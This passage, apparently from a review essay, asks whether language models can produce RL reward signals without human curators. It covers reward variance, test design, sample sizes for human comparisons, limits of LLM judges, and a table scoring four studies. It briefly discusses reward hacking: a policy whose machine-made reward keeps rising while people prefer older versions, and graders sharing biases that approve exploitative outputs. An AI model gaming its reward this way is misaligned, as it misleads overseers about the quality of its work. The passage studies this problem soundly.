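| Type of answer | How often the policy writes it | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Passable | 40% | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| Bad | 40% | 0.98 | 0.5 |
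| Gibberish | Almost never | 0 | 0 |

Reward A puts all six pairs of answer types in the right order. Reward B scores bad answers above passable ones, so it gets one pair wrong and its accuracy is 83%. The update used earlier for majority votes multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales. One such update raises the share of good answers from 20% to 20.2% under reward A and to 31% under reward B. The share passes 90% after 295 updates under A and seven under B.

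Nearly all of reward A's range separates gibberish from everything else, and this policy hardly ever writes gibberish. Reward A's variance is about 0.00006, compared with 0.066 for reward B. A developer could scale up the differences among the other answers, but that would also amplify any noise in them.

Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance slows training, no matter how accurate the reward is. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

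They confirmed the effect with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. One reward ranked answers as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. Training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on reward models that correctly ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. At first, training on one of these less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, the gains from inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell. The best reward model also differed between policies.

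A short experiment with one starting policy could therefore favour a machine-made reward only because its scores vary more. Researchers should report the score variance in every arm and repeat the comparison with several starting policies.

Some mistakes in a reward can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers if it already writes them often and they earn a fairly high reward. Scoring those answers too low can let it improve again. In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to satisfy two instructions at once, one much easier than the other. It could end up learning only the easy one when each earned half a point, but could learn both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both.

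Shang and colleagues then adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors that were unlikely to do harm. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

This work also used ArmoRM as the ground truth in its main experiments, so the exact correlations may depend on that choice. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reduces this risk by using each of ten reward models in turn as the ground truth for the other nine, which gives 90 pairings. This method would still miss a fault that all ten share, and machine-made rewards may well share it too.

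### What the test has to include

Both the average run and the best run should count, because LEARN-Opt's results differed greatly between them. The policies should also use random seeds that were not part of the search. With human-written metrics, LEARN-Opt's simulated ant averaged a speed of 8.12 on the seed used in the search but 7.01 on new ones. The original reward gave 7.04, so LEARN-Opt appears to beat it only on the search seed.

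Training should continue well after the curated policy stops improving, because a reward that passes at step 200 may still fail at step 1,000. Comparing policies that have moved equally far from their starting point also helps, since a flat reward can look safe only because it barely moves the policy.

Some test tasks should be absent from the model's pretraining data. A language model has probably read many reward functions for balancing a pole, and it may be recalling one of them when asked for one. Researchers could invent a robot with an unusual body, or write the rules of a new game after the model's training cutoff.

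The preferences should include some that a model wouldn't guess, such as a magazine's rule that every review must open with the book's worst sentence. Otherwise, a model could pass by giving everyone what most people like. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on personal preferences, and reports that its scores predict the quality of trained policies significantly better than other benchmarks' scores do.

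A fair test would state the unusual preference in the task description. If the description left it out, a human curator who had never met the user would fail too. Adding an arm with such a curator would be useful because it would separate human judgement from information about the user, which curators normally supply together. If this curator does no better than the language model, the model lacked information about the user.

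Open-ended tasks need their own results, because one average over code, mathematics and condolence letters could hide a failure on the letters.

Finally, the graders should not come from the same source as the reward. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of how well language models judge other models' use of software tools, all six judges failed in similar ways on hard cases, probably because of biases in shared training data. A grader with the same biases as the reward would approve the outputs that exploited those biases. This rule shouldn't apply to the reward model and the policy, since Malik and colleagues found that training works best when both come from the same line of models.

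### How many human comparisons it takes

Suppose the researchers want to show that a policy trained without a curator is no more than 3 points worse in win rate than a curated one. If the two are equally good, readers will prefer the uncurated policy's answers 50% of the time, so the researchers need to establish that the true rate is above 47%. They accept a 5% risk of declaring success when the rate is only 47%, and they want an 80% chance of success if the policies are truly equal. The number of comparisons is

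$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times0.5\times0.5}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}700,$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 1,700 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.2 points, and the uncurated policy passes if it wins at least 49%. A margin of 1 point would take about 15,500 comparisons.

That is affordable, but it covers only one pair of policies on one kind of task. Another run of the same methods would produce different policies. If the win rate varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the researchers need at least 18 pairs to bring the standard error down to 1.2 points, however many comparisons the readers make. Most teams could probably train that many pairs only with small models.

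A language-model judge could take over some of the grading. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* analyses a scheme in which the judge grades every case and people grade a small sample, which the researchers use to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Adding the judge's verdicts is then worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The paper proves that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates. The factor is then at most 2, which is where the earlier limit of half the labels comes from. The bound doesn't cover tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

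It also doesn't directly cover two equally good policies, because their win rate is 50% and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. But the formula still applies. If the judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of the comparisons and errs equally in both directions, then $\rho=2a-1$. A judge with 78.5% agreement, like the small one in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, would reduce the 1,700 human comparisons by a factor of about 1.5, to about 1,150. Agreement of 85%, which GPT-4 reached with experts on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, would reduce them to about 870.

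Leaving out the human sample altogether would be risky. If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time and all its errors favour one side, its estimate of the win rate can be off by 10 points, so it could give 40% or 60% for two equal policies. To guarantee a bias within a 3-point margin, the judge would have to agree with people at least 97% of the time.

The problem gets worse when the policy surpasses the grader. If the grader's own answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, a model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the grader got wrong. Among models that get right everything the grader does and more, the most accurate one therefore gets the lowest score.

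### How existing studies score

The table applies these requirements to four of the strongest studies described earlier. The second is Klissarov and colleagues' work on games and robots, and the third is Wen and colleagues' work training an assistant with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM).

| Requirement | LEARN-Opt | Pairwise judge for games and robots | ICM assistant | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
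| No human selection of rewards or runs | Partly | Mostly | Apparently | Mostly |
| Comparison with human curation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Random-reward control | No | No | No | No |
| Average over several runs | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Training long enough to expose a decline | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Tasks absent from pretraining | No | No | No | Partly |
| Preferences a model would not guess | No | No | Failed a separate test | No |
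| Open-ended tasks | No | No | Yes | No |
| Graders from a different source | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. Absolute Zero gets "partly" for new tasks because its model invents the training problems but is tested on public benchmarks. Its comparison with human curation is also partial, because the models it was compared with came from other developers and were trained differently.

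None of the four has a random-reward control. Fan and colleagues came closest in their work on web text, where they tested an untrained reward model and found that it produced most of the gain on one mathematics test. A similar control might have changed how some of the results in the table are interpreted.

The three studies with clearly independent graders all use tasks that a program can score. The ICM assistant is the only one trained on open-ended conversation, but its developer's own reward model graded it. A blind comparison would have needed about 1,700 human verdicts and cost little compared with the training, although it would have covered only one pair of runs.

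### What would refute independence

Failing the test does not necessarily refute independence. If the uncurated policy wins 48% of 1,700 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be 46% or 50%, so the result is inconclusive. If it wins 44%, the true rate is almost certainly below 47%, which would make the uncurated policy worse by more than the margin.

Even that would show only that one method fails. The claim is that language models *can* produce good enough rewards without a curator, and a bad prompt or a weak model could explain a single failure. Stronger evidence against the claim would be a gap that appears with several generators and starting policies and doesn't shrink as the models improve. The gap should also close when people select the rewards, but stay open when machines select them using the same amount of extra computation.

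A further arm would test whether the curator has to be human by having an unrelated model or a checking program select the rewards. If this closes the gap as well as human curation does, the uncurated reward lacked a check with different errors, which a machine can supply. If only people can close the gap, human judgement contributed something the machines lacked.

The most damaging result would come from an open-ended task with a clear description. Suppose that in most runs, the machine-made reward keeps rising while readers increasingly prefer older versions of the policy, and no automated check detects the problem. Suppose also that curators notice it after seeing a few dozen outputs and correct the reward. The reward would then depend on people for that kind of task, even if it needed little of their time. The same method might still work unaided on code, where running the program would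 have exposed the failure.
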